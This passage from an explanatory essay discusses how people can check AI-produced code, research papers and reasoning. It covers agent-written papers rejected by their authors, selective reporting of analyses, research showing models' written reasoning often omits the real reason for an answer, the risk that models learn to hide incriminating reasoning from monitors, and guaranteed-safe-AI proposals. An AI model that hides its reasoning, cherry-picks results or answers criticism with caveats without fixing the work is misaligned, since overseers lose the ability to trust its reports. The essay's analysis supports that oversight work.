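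Public code shows a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI research projects. By the second quarter of 2026, regular contributors typically submitted 183% more code than at the start of 2024. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the researchers give each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, on code with and without signs of AI use.

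Both studies concern what Jaffe and Quinn feared for mathematics, that there would be too much work to read carefully. Mathematicians can respond by asking for a Lean proof, but a software company can do that only for the parts of its product that somebody has specified.

### Research that its original authors rejected

Research papers are even further from theorems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked researchers who had written the paper to grade the result as they would a submission to a leading conference. The agent could not find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the question.

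They did this for two papers, one about controlling the "personas" that language models adopt and one about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was built for. For each, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of computing credit for the model and further credit for experiments. The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script that reproduced every result. Most of the team's collaborators had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix. But their reasoning from the experiments failed. In the second paper, the agent tested a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

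The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the people found later. On the same point, one reviewer wrote that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that the approach had no advantage. The agents' reviewing tool never recommended acceptance across the revisions, but it listed fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents added caveats instead of starting again. A written criticism does not stop an agent the way a rejection from Lean does, because the agent can respond to it without fixing anything.

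The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some of them.

Blind review, the usual alternative, is inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A kernel returns the same verdict on a file every time, and anyone can run it. An AI developer could submit many papers to inconsistent reviewers and report only the acceptances. Sutherland made the same complaint about OpenAI's unpublished failures.

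### When the reasoning matters

A Lean proof is equally valid whether an AI system found it on its first attempt or its twentieth, but the strength of an experimental result depends on how many analyses the system tried. Suppose an agent runs 20 independent analyses of data that contain no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of producing a false discovery. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent reports only that one, its paper looks the same as a paper by somebody who ran a single analysis and found something. A reader needs a record of what the agent did to tell the two papers apart.

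A reader who cannot check all of a program or report wants to know which tests the producer ran, which sources it rejected and where it guessed. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and learned things that were not in the papers. One agent, for example, had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but chose the first after five hours. They also looked for signs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results and found none. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily.

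A log of commands and results is fairly strong evidence, provided the agent cannot edit it. The reasoning that a model writes before it answers is weaker evidence, as AI developers have said. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument that left out the real reason for the answer.

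Those models are old by late 2026 standards, and the percentages may have changed. The difficulty remains, because developers train models mainly on their answers, and nothing forces the written reasoning to match whatever produced the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argued that reading a model's reasoning is still useful for catching misbehaviour. But they warned that some misbehaviour would escape notice and that later changes in training could make the reasoning less informative. A summary of the reasoning, which AGMAI requested and OpenAI supplied for ten of its results, is even further removed from whatever produced the answer.

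Written reasoning is therefore best used to find mistakes. A false step or an admission in the reasoning is a good reason to doubt the work, but the absence of both is a much weaker reason to trust it. If developers penalise models for incriminating reasoning, the reasoning may become less useful for finding mistakes, since a model can learn to leave the incriminating part out.

### Guaranteed safe AI

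Some researchers want to extend proof from programs to the behaviour of AI systems in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed doing this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

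A program that controls a water heater is a small example. The world model is that the heater raises the temperature by at most 2 degrees a minute when it is on, and that the water never warms up when it is off. The specification is that the water must stay below 90 degrees. The program reads a thermometer once a minute and turns the heater on only if the reading is below 87. If the water starts below 87, the proof takes two steps:

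- If the temperature is below 87, it is below 89 a minute later, even with the heater on.
- If the temperature is 87 or more, the heater is off, so the temperature does not rise. It therefore never reaches 89.

The proof is correct and covers every possible sequence of temperatures, which testing could not do. If the thermometer reads 5 degrees too low, though, the program keeps heating until the water is at 92 degrees, and the temperature can get close to 94. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to a heater with an accurate thermometer.

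This is Fetzer's objection again, and the defence that seL4's developers gave applies here too. Because the assumptions are explicit, an engineer can see that the safety guarantee depends on the thermometer and fit a second one. The defence is strong for water heaters, and probably for power grids and many industrial controls, because people know the physics and can state the danger as a number.

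The case for formal verification is much weaker for an AI system that advises people, writes reports or does business on the internet. The world model would have to predict how people respond to what they read, and no theory of that is as reliable as the theory of heat. The specification would have to define harm, which is hard to define precisely, as "helpful" is. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who says he quite likes formal verification, objected that many papers promoting it "substantially over-claim". He found none of three common reasons for promoting it sufficient, and favours a portfolio of methods.

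Supporters of the proposal can reply that only part of the system needs to be verified. An unverified AI system could suggest actions while a small verified program blocks any that break a stated limit, much as Flyspeck let untrusted software search for numbers that HOL Light then checked. This method enforces only the stated limits. The verified program can stop the AI system from heating the water past 90 degrees or exceeding its budget, but someone else has to judge whether the system's advice about the buses was good.
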